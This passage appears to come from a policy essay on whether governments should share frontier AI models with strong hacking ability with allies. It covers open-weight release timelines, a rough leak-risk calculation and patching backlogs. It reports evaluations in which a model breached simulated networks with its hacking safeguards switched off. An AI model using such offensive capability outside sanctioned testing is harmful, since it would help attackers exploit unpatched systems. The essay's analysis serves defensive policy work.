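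In June, Washington barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5. By December, AISI had tested it against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the results. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, so anyone can now download it, including the foreigners barred from using Mythos 5.

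ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, about two months before everyone could get a similar model. The American organisations that Washington approved on 26 June had at least four months. The restriction delayed the EU's defenders by more than two months, and would have delayed an attacker willing to wait for the open model by only about five months.

The same interval changes the illustrative calculation. Suppose the attacker's 10 per cent risk is spread evenly over two years, and open models or published papers would give the attacker the same help after six months. A leak then brings the danger forward by only six months and adds 2.5 percentage points, not ten. Sharing is then worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below 40 per cent.

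A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, built with no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run with its hacking safeguards switched off. In December, the open models available to attackers were still well behind the best closed ones, and to that extent Washington's lead was worth protecting.

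AISI measured how quickly hacking capability spreads, and other skills may spread faster or slower. Safety research does not spread along with capability. An ally will face strong open models within months whether or not anyone shares research with it, and test results and detection methods are more useful to it before those models arrive than after.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Shared models have clearly helped defenders find flaws, but repairs lag. By late May, most of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no patch. Anthropic counted flaws rather than prevented attacks, so its figures do not measure how much safer anyone became.

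Pressure on the people who fix software flaws grew in the autumn. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in software including the code-hosting platform GitLab. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were strained, and he sees this as a sign that the system is working, since more people are patching. But attackers can also read the disclosures, and delays in patching give them more time to exploit the flaws.

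If flaws are found faster than they can be repaired, a government gains little by giving one more ally a model that finds flaws in the same public software. Sharing finished patches is safer, and access to the model matters mainly for code that an allied bank or ministry wrote for itself. A list of unpatched flaws would do the most harm if it leaked, and it is of little use to an ally that can neither switch off the affected systems nor help write the patches.

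Time also limits how far allies can follow the advice in *Safety Not Guaranteed* about waiting before sharing. If attackers can download a comparable model after five months, an ally warned three months late has two months left to act. A method of detecting an attack should therefore be shared early, since it would lead few people to deploy a riskier system. A partial fix that might persuade a cautious ministry to put an unreliable agent in charge of hospital records is a better candidate for delay.
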